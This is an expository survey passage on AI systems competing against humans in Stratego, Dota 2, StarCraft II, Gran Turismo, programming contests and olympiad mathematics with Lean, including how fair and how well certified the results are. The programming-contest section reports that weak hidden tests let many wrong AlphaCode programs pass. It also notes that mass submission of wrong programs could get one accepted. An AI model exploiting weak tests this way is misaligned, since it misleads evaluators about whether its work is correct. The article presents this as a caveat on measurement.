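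Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues dispute this account in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). Most serious players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. Sokota and colleagues have a competing interest because they built a rival system, but later results support their criticism. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

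### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues' system, Ataraxos, also learns by self-play with a penalty that damps the circling. The penalty pulls the network towards random play. Both the penalty and the size of each update start large and shrink as training goes on. When the researchers weakened the penalty too quickly, the network improved fast at first but lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

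Ataraxos also searches, which DeepNash did not. A separate network, trained on self-play games, estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. To choose a move, the program:

1. uses this network to generate plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces;
2. tries each candidate move in them, plays on for up to 40 moves and estimates who is winning;
3. raises the probability of the moves that did well, with the same kind of penalty as in training;
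4. picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

The search does not need to list all 10³³ arrangements, and it took about 1.3 seconds per move. It added about 120 rating points. When the researchers removed the penalty for departing from the network's original strategy, the program became about 360 points weaker than with no search at all, because it relied too heavily on the opponent playing as the network would.

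Ataraxos's final training runs would have cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues put the cost of DeepNash's training at $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on a developer's memory of how long it took. Ataraxos also learned from about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Good Stratego play is partly random, so strong players lose to weaker ones more often than in chess, and the researchers wanted enough games to allow for this. If the two were equally strong, Ataraxos would have about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 games that weren't drawn. This assumes the games were independent, although Niemeijer could change his approach from game to game.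 He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for each win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

These results are strong evidence that Ataraxos plays better than humans, including one who was looking for weaknesses. They do not establish an upper limit on how exploitable it is. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a flaw, while the program that learned to beat KataGo had about a million. Sokota and colleagues have published their code, so others can attempt a similar attack.

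The same approach worked in Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side. Without search, the program beat Niemeijer, then the top-ranked player, by 26 games to 21, with three draws. With search, it won a second series by 31 to 14, with five draws, even though he had already played 50 games against a similar opponent.

A simpler method has since succeeded in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics chips, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. The second result is less conclusive, since an evenly matched player would do at least that well in about 3 per cent of 50-game series. But the program also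 finished first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play.

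## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: disputed conditions for a fair match

Stratego players take turns, but in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II everyone acts at once, and it helps to react quickly, click accurately and see much of the map at the same time. Both games have exact win conditions, which the game software applies automatically. A Dota 2 match ends when one team destroys the main building in the other team's base, and a StarCraft II player loses when all their buildings are gone. But a program connected directly to the software doesn't have to look at a screen or move a mouse, so a win may reflect better decisions or just better access to the game.

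### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, and each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Players collect gold and experience to strengthen their heroes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which controlled a team with five copies of one neural network.

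The network learned by self-play from June 2018 to April 2019, playing 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. At its peak, training used more than 170,000 processors to run the games and about 1,500 graphics chips to adjust the network. During those months the team revised the training, let the network handle more parts of the game and moved to new versions of Dota 2, adapting the trained network more than 20 times instead of starting again. After the project's main match, the team trained a new network from scratch on the final version of the game. This took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for the original network, which the new one beat in over 98 per cent of games.

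### Why winning alone was a poor signal

A match lasts about 45 minutes, in which OpenAI Five made some 20,000 decisions per hero. The result alone gives little indication of which decisions mattered. Training also gave less weight to rewards further in the future. With a time horizon of H seconds, a reward t seconds away counts for roughly

e^(−t/H)

of its full value. At a horizon of 180 seconds, one of the shorter settings the team used, a win 45 minutes away counts for e^(−15), or less than a millionth. At 840 seconds, the longest setting, it counts for about 4 per cent. Early in a match, the network therefore had to learn mostly from other rewards.

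The team chose these rewards from its own knowledge of the game. Some examples:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Losing one's own hero | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |

The reward for killing a hero was negative because a kill also brought gold and experience, whose combined reward was too high. Every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40 per cent for each ten minutes of play, so a barracks destroyed after half an hour was worth 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3. The team also subtracted the opponents' average reward, so an exchange that benefited both sides equally earned nothing.

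Another adjustment controlled how far teammates shared rewards. If a hero earned ρ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

If one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing, the average is 0.2. With τ at 0.3, the first hero receives 0.76 and the others receive 0.06 each. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.2. The developers started τ at 0.3 so that each hero got clear feedback on its own fighting, and later raised it to 1.

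In a small test, Berner and colleagues removed all the rewards except the one for winning and lengthened the horizon to an hour. The program still learned, though much more slowly, and reached a rating of 155. On the same scale, random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 105 and the final OpenAI Five 254. The program could therefore learn from winning alone, but the test was too small to show whether it could have become a champion that way.

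### From defeat to the world champions

In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost two of three private games to the professional Team Secret. It then lost both its games at The International, the annual world championship, to paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese players. At this stage it relied on large early fights and had no way to recover if they went badly. The match conditions had also changed a few days before The International, when its developers adopted the normal rule of one courier (a unit that carries items to the heroes) per side and removed some inputs that they had labelled "cheating" observations in their own records.

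OpenAI Five won its next ten games against professional teams. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, the first time an AI system had beaten world champions at an esport. A team evenly matched with its opponents would win 12 games in a row about once in 4,000 attempts.

These games used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once. The small pool helped OpenAI Five choose its heroes, which teams do in turn before a match. The developers calculated its chance of winning with each of the 4.9 million possible pairs of line-ups, then used minimax search to pick its heroes. With all 117 heroes there would have been about 2 × 10¹⁶ pairs, too many to list. In the first game against OG, the program's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 52.8 to 65.1 per cent after OG's first choice.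 That estimate was based on games the program had played against itself, so it may not have been accurate against people.

OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values from the game's programming interface several times a second. A human could have found nearly all the same information, but only by moving around the map and clicking on things. The program reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for people in laboratory tests. Berner and colleagues doubt that these differences distorted the comparison much. Still, the match with OG doesn't show how much of the program's advantage came from better strategy and how much from better awareness of the map.

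OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 per cent, and 29 teams beat it at least once. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had started. Excluding those games, its win rate was 99.0 per cent. Four days of public play was a much weaker search for flaws than the million training games used to develop the attack on KataGo.

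### AlphaStar's first matches

In StarCraft II two players gather resources, build bases and command armies that can include hundreds of units. Each plays one of three races, which have different units and call for different strategies. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind presented the games in January 2019. Every game used the same map and the same race, which was not the one Wünsch played professionally.

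Critics objected that AlphaStar could see every visible part of the map at once, while a person sees one screenful and a small overview. They also argued that it could issue bursts of precise commands in battle that no human could match. An early version that had to move a camera around the map lost a further game to Komincz. A single loss by a prototype proves little, but it added to the suspicion that the wider view had helped AlphaStar.

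DeepMind then consulted professional players and Blizzard, the game's developer, and changed the conditions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes the new version of AlphaStar, which had to move a camera to see enemy units in full and could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It acted about 110 milliseconds after each observation and waited an average of 370 milliseconds before the next observation. Depending on the race, it averaged about 200 to 260 actions per minute, compared with 230 to 320 for human players, and its fastest bursts were slower than theirs.

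Some differences remained. For example, AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map, and hit targets outside the camera view more accurately than people can. Wünsch said the new conditions felt "very fair", but by then he was on the research team. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted definition of fairness for such matches.

### A league of specialised opponents

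AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players using 971,000 recorded games. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for winning and, unlike OpenAI Five's training, did not give less weight to distant results. AlphaStar was also rewarded for following strategies taken from human games and penalized for straying too far from human-like play. In a smaller experiment, the full method reached a rating of 1,540, while a version without human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent. An agent that starts by playing at random is very unlikely to discover the thousands of steps needed to build a new kind of army and use it well.

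Self-play also tended to go in circles, as in rock, paper, scissors, with the program forgetting how to beat strategies it had stopped meeting. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league of three kinds of player:

- The main agents had to beat everyone. About a third of their games were against current main agents, and most of the rest were against saved versions of players in the league.
- The main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, much as the Go attackers trained to beat KataGo.
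- The league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

An exploiter could use a strategy that would fail against anyone but the main agents, because its purpose was to expose weaknesses for them to fix. Main agents most often played the past opponents they found hardest to beat. Each opponent was selected with a weight of (1 − x)^p, where x is the share of games the agent won against it and p sets how strongly the selection favours difficult opponents. If p is 2 and an agent beats three past opponents in 100, 80 and 50 per cent of games, their weights are 0, 0.04 and 0.25. The agent then plays the third opponent 86 per cent of the time and never plays the first.

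Twelve agents trained for 44 days and left almost 900 saved players in the league. In smaller experiments, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

### What the 99.8 per cent ranking means

The final version of AlphaStar anonymously played 30 games as each race on Blizzard's public matchmaking system. It placed above 99.8 per cent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls the system the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game.

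AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of 90,000 players, but that left about 180 above it, so this was not a win over the best humans. Its ratings for the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, all below the 6,334 that the researchers calculated for Wünsch from his own recent games. The earlier 5–0 results against professionals came from a version with a wider view and looser limits on its actions, so they aren't evidence that the later version could beat the best humans.

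The ranking also measures average strength against opponents who did not know they were facing AlphaStar. DeepMind stopped an earlier round of testing after players worked out which account AlphaStar was using. Vinyals and colleagues note that their test does not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

Sony's program Gran Turismo Sophy drives in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation racing game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that in July 2021 the program set faster laps than three top drivers, each on a different track. On the same day, four copies of it lost a team event 86–70 to four leading Japanese drivers. After further training, with a larger network and more varied opponents, it won the October rematch 104–52.

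Finishing first is an exact condition, but human stewards also penalise drivers for unfair contact, and their judgement depends on the circumstances. The researchers first tried to penalise the program according to who was at fault in a collision, but stewards and test drivers found its driving much too aggressive. They then penalised it for every collision, regardless of fault, and added a further penalty for hitting a car from behind. On the fastest track, raising the general penalty made the program timid, so they added a separate penalty for contact that was likely to count as unsporting. Even so, the program received two penalties for excessive contact on that track in October, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

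Racing only against copies of itself also left the program badly prepared for human opponents. A human might brake slightly earlier than a copy would, and the program would hit the back of the car and be blamed for the collision. The researchers therefore added other opponents, including the game's slower built-in drivers.

The program had precise data on every nearby car, including those behind it, and could respond in about 25 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 often quoted for professional athletes. But it could not change gear manually or adjust its traction control, as expert drivers do. Wurman and colleagues retrained it with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. Each version still lapped one track faster than the best human, so quick reactions are unlikely to explain its speed when driving alone. They did not report the same test for races in traffic, where reaction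 time may matter more.

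## Competitive programming: solutions judged by hidden tests

Programming contests avoid most of the disputes about reaction times and camera views. People and AI systems read the same problem and send their programs to a server, which runs them and returns a verdict. But an AI system can use its computing power to write thousands of programs in the time a person needs for one.

### A contest problem and its tests

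*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Backspace, a medium-difficulty problem from Codeforces, a website that holds weekly contests. Given two strings of letters, s and t, a program must decide whether someone typing s can produce t if they may press the Backspace key instead of any letter. Backspace deletes the last letter on the screen, if there is one. Typing "ababa" can produce "ba", if Backspace replaces the first and fourth letters, but it cannot produce "bb".

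A simple program would try every choice of letters to replace. Five letters give 32 choices, but each extra letter doubles the number, and the strings can have 100,000 letters. The time limit is two seconds. A fast solution compares the two strings from the end. If the last letters match, it moves one letter to the left in both. If they don't, the last letter of s must be replaced by a key press that also deletes the letter before it, so the program skips two letters of s. With "ababa" and "bb", it skips two letters, then two more, and is left with a single "a" that doesn't match, so the answer is no. Even the longest string takes at most 100,000 steps.

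The problem statement includes a few example inputs with the right outputs. The hidden tests include many more, some long enough to catch slow programs. Contestants learn whether a program passed, but not always why it failed.

The penalty for a wrong submission depends on the contest. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer. A problem counts as solved only when a program passes every test, and the number of problems solved decides the ranking. Total time breaks ties, with 20 minutes added for each wrong submission on a problem the team later solves, so a solution accepted at minute 90 after two failures counts as 130 minutes. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives partial credit. It divides each problem into subtasks, some of which allow only small inputs, so a slow program can still earn points. Contestants may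 submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask.

### Why many attempts help

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.1 per cent and 1,000 attempts, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right |
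|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

If p is zero, more attempts don't help. In a real set of problems p varies widely, so the benefit is more gradual than in the table. Li and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in attempts raised the share of problems solved by roughly the same number of percentage points.

The formula counts a success if any of the programs is correct, but only submitted programs count in a contest. If the limit is ten submissions, ten programs picked at random from 1,000 have a 1 per cent chance of including a correct one, the same as if the system had written only ten. Writing the other 990 helps only if the system can tell which programs are more likely to be correct.

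The examples in the problem statement help the system choose which programs to submit. Suppose 99 per cent of the programs fail them, which is about the share for AlphaCode, the system that Li and colleagues built. A correct program always passes, so about ten of the 1,000 remain. The system can submit them all, which brings its chance of solving the problem back to roughly 63 per cent. On a harder problem, with p at 0.001 per cent, the system needs 100,000 attempts for the same chance of writing a correct program. About 1,000 programs then pass the examples and perhaps one of them is right, so ten random picks again have only a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

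### AlphaCode

AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in 2022, was a language model trained on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on human solutions to about 13,000 contest problems. It wrote up to a million programs per problem, half in Python and half in C++. To make the programs more varied, its prompts included randomly chosen hints about topic and difficulty. It then discarded the programs that failed the problem's example tests, which left none for about a tenth of the problems and tens of thousands for many others.

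To choose among these, the researchers trained a second model to write new test inputs. The right outputs for these inputs were unknown, but AlphaCode could run the remaining programs on them and group those that gave the same results. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that this works because programs can be wrong in many different ways, while correct ones tend to give the same results. The method can fail if many programs share a mistake.

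With ten submissions per problem, the best version solved 21.0 per cent of 117 problems when it wrote 1,000 programs for each, and 34.2 per cent when it wrote a million. Without grouping, it solved 31.8 per cent with a million programs. The system would have solved considerably more if it could have submitted every program it wrote.

The researchers also simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average, 54.3 per cent of participants did better than AlphaCode, but this figure depended on how fast the researchers assumed it would work. It would have been 48.4 per cent if AlphaCode had written its programs instantly and 77.2 per cent if it had used all the available time. More hardware could therefore have improved its ranking without any change to the programs it wrote.

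### Wrong programs that passed the tests

Li and colleagues also checked how reliable their tests were. They took 50 problems that a smaller version of the model had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. Of the programs accepted by the tests they had originally collected, 62 per cent were wrong, and 88 per cent were wrong or too slow. One reason was that Codeforces cuts off tests longer than about 400 characters when it displays them, so the collection lacked many of the long inputs that expose slow programs.

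The researchers made more tests by altering existing inputs, and kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped the evaluation problems that still had too few tests. Among programs that passed the tests, these changes reduced the share that were wrong to 4 per cent, but 46 per cent were still wrong or too slow. The 34.2 per cent figure therefore includes some problems that would not have counted as solved in a real contest. The Codeforces ranking doesn't have this weakness, because the website ran its own full tests. Benchmarks for software engineering have similar faults.

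The formula for repeated attempts applies to these errors too. If each wrong program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the tests, a system that submits 1,000 wrong programs will probably get at least one accepted. Li and colleagues limited AlphaCode to ten submissions partly to prevent this.

### Reasoning models at the 2024 olympiad

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares two ways of choosing which solutions to submit. In 2024 the company entered the IOI with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming problems. It competed under the contestants' limits of ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem.

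OpenAI's staff designed the method of selection by hand, along the same lines as AlphaCode's:

1. They split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each one (elsewhere the paper gives this number per problem).
2. The model wrote other programs to generate 256 random test inputs, and more programs to check that these inputs were valid.
3. The system grouped the solutions by their outputs and ranked the groups, using a learned score and the results on the example tests.
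4. It submitted the best-ranked programs, starting with the hardest subtasks. Once it had solved an easy subtask, it used that solution to rule out candidates for harder ones.

The researchers later tested o3, a newer model, on the same problems without any of this. It wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and they submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce.

| System | Submissions per problem | How the programs were chosen | Points out of 600 |
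|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-built method | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computation | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The third row shows that o1-ioi had written enough good programs for gold but could not pick them out. The hand-built selection method gained 57 points over random choice, a little more than a quarter of the 206 available. In the actual contest, o1-ioi ranked in the 49th percentile.

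During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. When it was hard to tell whether a fast program was right, o3 often wrote a slow, simple one too and compared their outputs on small inputs. OpenAI concludes that training had made the hand-built method unnecessary. But o3 was also a stronger model, so the comparison does not show whether it selected programs better or wrote better ones. OpenAI ran o3 after the contest, but says that the model's training data ended before then and that a search found none of the problems in it.

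We can't tell from these results how much the models learned from the tests themselves. Ginsburg breaks down the gain for the much smaller model that specialised training took from 130 to 291 points on the 2025 IOI problems. All but 11 of the extra points came from training it to imitate a stronger model's solutions and working, and the rest came from reinforcement learning. When the researchers skipped the imitation, reinforcement learning raised the score from 130 to about 149. Their reinforcement learning was brief, and only 3,219 of their 22,000 problems were suitable for it, partly because the tests had to be reliable and quick to run. A longer run might have gained more, as OpenAI's experience with o3 suggests.

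### The 2025 olympiad and the ICPC finals

At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system reached gold-medal level. Only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher, according to The Decoder. A year earlier, o1-ioi had finished near the middle.

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, note that companies often claim such results without disclosing their methods. They reached gold level on the same problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, by generating many programs, grouping them by behaviour and submitting programs from each of the best groups in turn. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports gold level on both the IOI and ICPC problems of 2025 with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model. Gold-level results therefore do not depend on secret methods. However, tests run after a contest are weaker evidence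 than live entries because the solutions may already be public.

The 2025 ICPC World Finals took place in Baku on 4 September. The 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, and the best team solved 11. OpenAI's system solved all 12. According to OpenAI staff quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. Its first submission was correct for 11 problems, and its ninth was correct for the hardest. The models could run their programs but had no internet access, and OpenAI says it had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC. The eight failed submissions would have added 160 minutes to a team's time, but time only breaks ties, and no team solved all 12.

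Google's system, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved ten problems. Lin and Cheng (2025) say in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that it worked remotely and started ten minutes after the teams, with the same five-hour limit. Several copies of the model proposed solutions, ran and tested them, and used the results of all the attempts to improve them. The system's total time of 677 minutes would have placed it second among the teams.

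Both systems solved Problem C, which no human team did, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025). The task was to fill a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible through a network of ducts. Each duct could be open, closed or partly open, so there were infinitely many possible settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a numerical priority. For any fixed priorities, a standard method finds the best duct settings, and a minimax theorem shows that the priorities that restrict the flow most give the solution to the original problem. The program could find these priorities quickly by repeatedly narrowing its search range, because the flow varied with the priorities like the height of a bowl, with a single lowest point.

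The IOI also gives more feedback than the ICPC. Ginsburg's systems submitted ten programs at a time and used the verdicts to write better ones. On the IOI problems, where the verdict includes a score for each subtask, the larger model rose from 344 points after the first round to 502 after the fifth. On the ICPC problems, where the verdict is only pass or fail, it went from solving 9.0 problems to 9.6 after two rounds and then stopped improving.

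### Contests without a perfect answer

The AtCoder World Tour Finals have two divisions. Problems in the algorithm division have exact answers, like those at the ICPC. In the heuristic division, contestants work on one problem that is too hard to solve perfectly, and a formula scores each program on the quality of its answers. The win condition is still exact, but there may be no way to know how far the best entry is from the best possible one.

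In July 2025 an OpenAI model finished second in the ten-hour heuristic final. It led for much of the contest before Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI.

That December, ALE-Agent won a regular AtCoder heuristic contest, beating 804 people in four hours. The Japanese company Sakana AI had built it on models from OpenAI and Google. The problem was to plan the production of machines that make other machines. The agent valued machines that had not yet started working as if they were already running, an approach the organisers had not expected. But according to CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026), the agent's rating over all its contests would place it only 66th among active users, and in earlier contests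 it had finished between 8th and 53rd.

### The 2026 AtCoder finals

The evidence from the 2026 finals is stronger because OpenAI's system won both divisions, each against 12 of the world's best programmers. For the heuristic division, the organisers chose a problem they thought would favour people. The Korean journalist 안 describes the task in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁* as placing mirrors, beam splitters and light-absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 stage to produce 100 given levels of brightness. Contestants could change parts at most 200 times, so they needed a layout that could produce many levels with few changes.

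A human briefly took the lead on the second day, but the AI finished close to the maximum of 50 billion points, about seven times the best human score. This ratio depends on the scoring formula, so it does not mean that the AI was seven times as good. Dębiak told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match the result, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

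The algorithm final took place the next day and lasted seven hours. The Chinese programmer jiangly solved the first problem before the AI did. The AI had usually solved all the problems from earlier contests in under an hour, but after two hours it still hadn't solved two of the five, despite several attempts. It solved one of these after about three hours and the other after nearly six, following five wrong submissions. It won by 8,300 points to 4,300.

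Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it to increase the computation spent on each problem. It had no internet access. He also said that OpenAI's systems could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

### The 2026 informatics olympiad

The 2026 IOI took place in Tashkent from 9 to 15 August, with nearly 400 contestants. People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) names Xu Qiwen of China as the winner. Xu scored 498.27 points, and a gold medal required 361.12. Ginsburg and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA ran their system unofficially, and it beat Xu's score with 535.4.

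The system's developers had used the 2025 problems to decide how to train and run it, but they ran it on the 2026 problems before these became public, so it could not have learned the solutions. They believe it is the first AI system to outscore the top contestant on any IOI problem set. There seems to be no published AI result yet for the 2026 ICPC World Finals.

### Computing power and certification

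The AI systems and human contestants had equal time in these contests but unequal resources. An ICPC team of three shares one computer, while Google's system ran several copies of its model at once, each able to run code. Google and OpenAI have not published how many processors their systems used in the 2025 finals or what the runs cost. Minaiev did not say how much extra computation the 2026 AtCoder system used. Sakana AI said that ALE-Agent's win cost about $1,300 in model fees.

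The number of programs a system writes is a poor guide to how much computation it uses. AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs per problem and o3 wrote about a thousand, but o3 worked through each attempt at length before answering.

The organisers certified less than the headlines suggest. OpenAI says it sent its ICPC programs to an official judge, who assessed them alongside the teams' entries. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but did not validate its system, processes or underlying model. The main evidence for the claims about training, tools and internet access is therefore the companies' own statements.

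The AI competed in an exhibition match at an AtCoder event that OpenAI sponsored. The organisers offered 600,000 yen to any finalist who won the contest and beat the AI, but instead gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards. The IOI did not supervise NVIDIA's run or include it in the rankings. NVIDIA plans to release the model and the code for running and evaluating it. Others could then repeat the test, but the problems would no longer be unseen.

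## Mathematical olympiads: from human graders to machine-checked proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Each country sends up to six contestants, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). Contestants submit written proofs, which can't be marked with hidden tests, so human graders award up to seven points per problem, with some points for partial progress.

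Some AI systems write olympiad proofs in Lean, so that a computer can check every step, while others write them in ordinary prose for people to grade. A system that relied on Lean was the first to reach medal level, in 2024, but prose systems scored higher a year later.

### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem and proof in Lean. The theorem is an example from *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which describes DeepMind's AlphaProof.

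```
theorem swap_and : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line contains the theorem's name and formal statement: for all propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true. The other two lines are the proof, and each is a tactic, a command that changes what remains to be proved. The tactic `intro` takes two arbitrary propositions and gives the name h to the assumption that both are true. Lean then displays the assumption, h : P ∧ Q, and the goal, Q ∧ P. In the last line, h.2 is the second half of the assumption, which proves Q, and h.1 is the first half, which proves P. Together they prove the goal. If they were swapped, Lean would report an error, because h.1 proves P where a proof of Q is needed.

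The tactics build a single object called a proof term. Here it is a function that takes P, Q and a proof of "P and Q", and returns a proof of "Q and P". The kernel, a small core program, checks that this function returns what the formal statement requires. If a faulty tactic produces a bad proof term, the kernel should reject it. People therefore need to trust only the kernel, not the thousands of lines of code in the tactics, although the kernel itself has had faults.

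Some tactics do much more work than these. One problem from the 2020 olympiad asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) × aᵃ × bᵇ × cᶜ × dᵈ < 1

whenever a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1. AlphaProof's proof has just two steps. It first applies a theorem from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which implies that aᵃ × bᵇ × cᶜ × dᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². It then passes the remaining inequality to an automatic tactic, with a few expressions as hints. A human reader would struggle to see why the hints are enough, but the kernel can check the whole argument that the tactic constructs.

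### Proof search as a game

Hubert and colleagues compare this process to a single-player game. The position is the current list of assumptions and goals, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when Lean accepts the finished proof. A program can therefore search through possible proofs much as AlphaZero searches through possible games.

But a theorem prover has no opponent to set it challenges of the right difficulty. It needs a supply of statements to prove, and it learns little if they are all too easy or all too hard. People had written far too few problems in Lean to train a system on the scale of AlphaZero.

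The set of moves is also unbounded. A Go player never has more than 362 options, including a pass, but a tactic is a piece of text that can introduce any mathematical object. If the goal is to show that some prime number is larger than n, a good move is to define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1, so p must be larger than n. A program can't pick this move from a list of legal ones, so it has to write the definition itself.

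### How AlphaProof learned

To get enough problems, DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each problem. Shortly before the 2024 olympiad, the translator got only 60 per cent of a sample of 50 past olympiad problems right with one attempt at each.

Mistranslations did little harm to training. A wrong translation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Lean can check the result either way, so the system would not learn from a wrong label even if the problem differed from the one intended.

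AlphaProof did not start from random play, as AlphaZero had. Its neural network first trained on a large collection of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples of proof steps from Mathlib. The main training after that repeated four steps:

1. A scheduling program chooses a formal statement and asks AlphaProof, at random, to prove or disprove it.
2. The network suggests six tactics at a time and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses these outputs to decide which lines to pursue.
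3. Lean checks every step. If the search runs out of its allotted computation without a proof or disproof, the system discards the attempt.
4. Training adjusts the network towards the tactics in the successful proofs and disproofs, and towards the number of steps they actually took.

The scheduling program partly makes up for the lack of an opponent. It gives full weight to statements that AlphaProof has barely tried or solves only sometimes. A statement that AlphaProof keeps failing to solve gets a tenth of that weight, and one it has proved 12 times in a row gets a thousandth. The program drops any statement that AlphaProof has disproved.

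The search resembles AlphaZero's but must also handle goals that split into parts. To prove "Q and P", a tactic can create separate goals for Q and P, both of which must be proved. AlphaProof scores such a split by its longest part. Suppose split A leaves two parts that need 3 and 8 more steps, and split B leaves two that need 6 each. A has fewer steps in total, 11 compared with 12, but B scores better because its longest part is 6 steps instead of 8. This scoring favors splits into parts of similar difficulty. The search then prioritizes whichever unproved part appears hardest.

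The main training, in which the system learned to prove formal statements, took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's specialised chips running for 20 days. Producing the statements took about 100,000 chip-days.

### Training on a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the test. Gemini wrote variants of the target problem, including simpler cases, more general versions and possible intermediate results. Another program made small changes to the problem's assumptions and goals, bringing the total to hundreds of thousands of variants for each problem. A copy of AlphaProof then trained on the variants and the original, using the same method as before. Even if the original was much too hard at first, the copy could learn by making progress on the easier variants.

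Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Experts had translated both sets into Lean.

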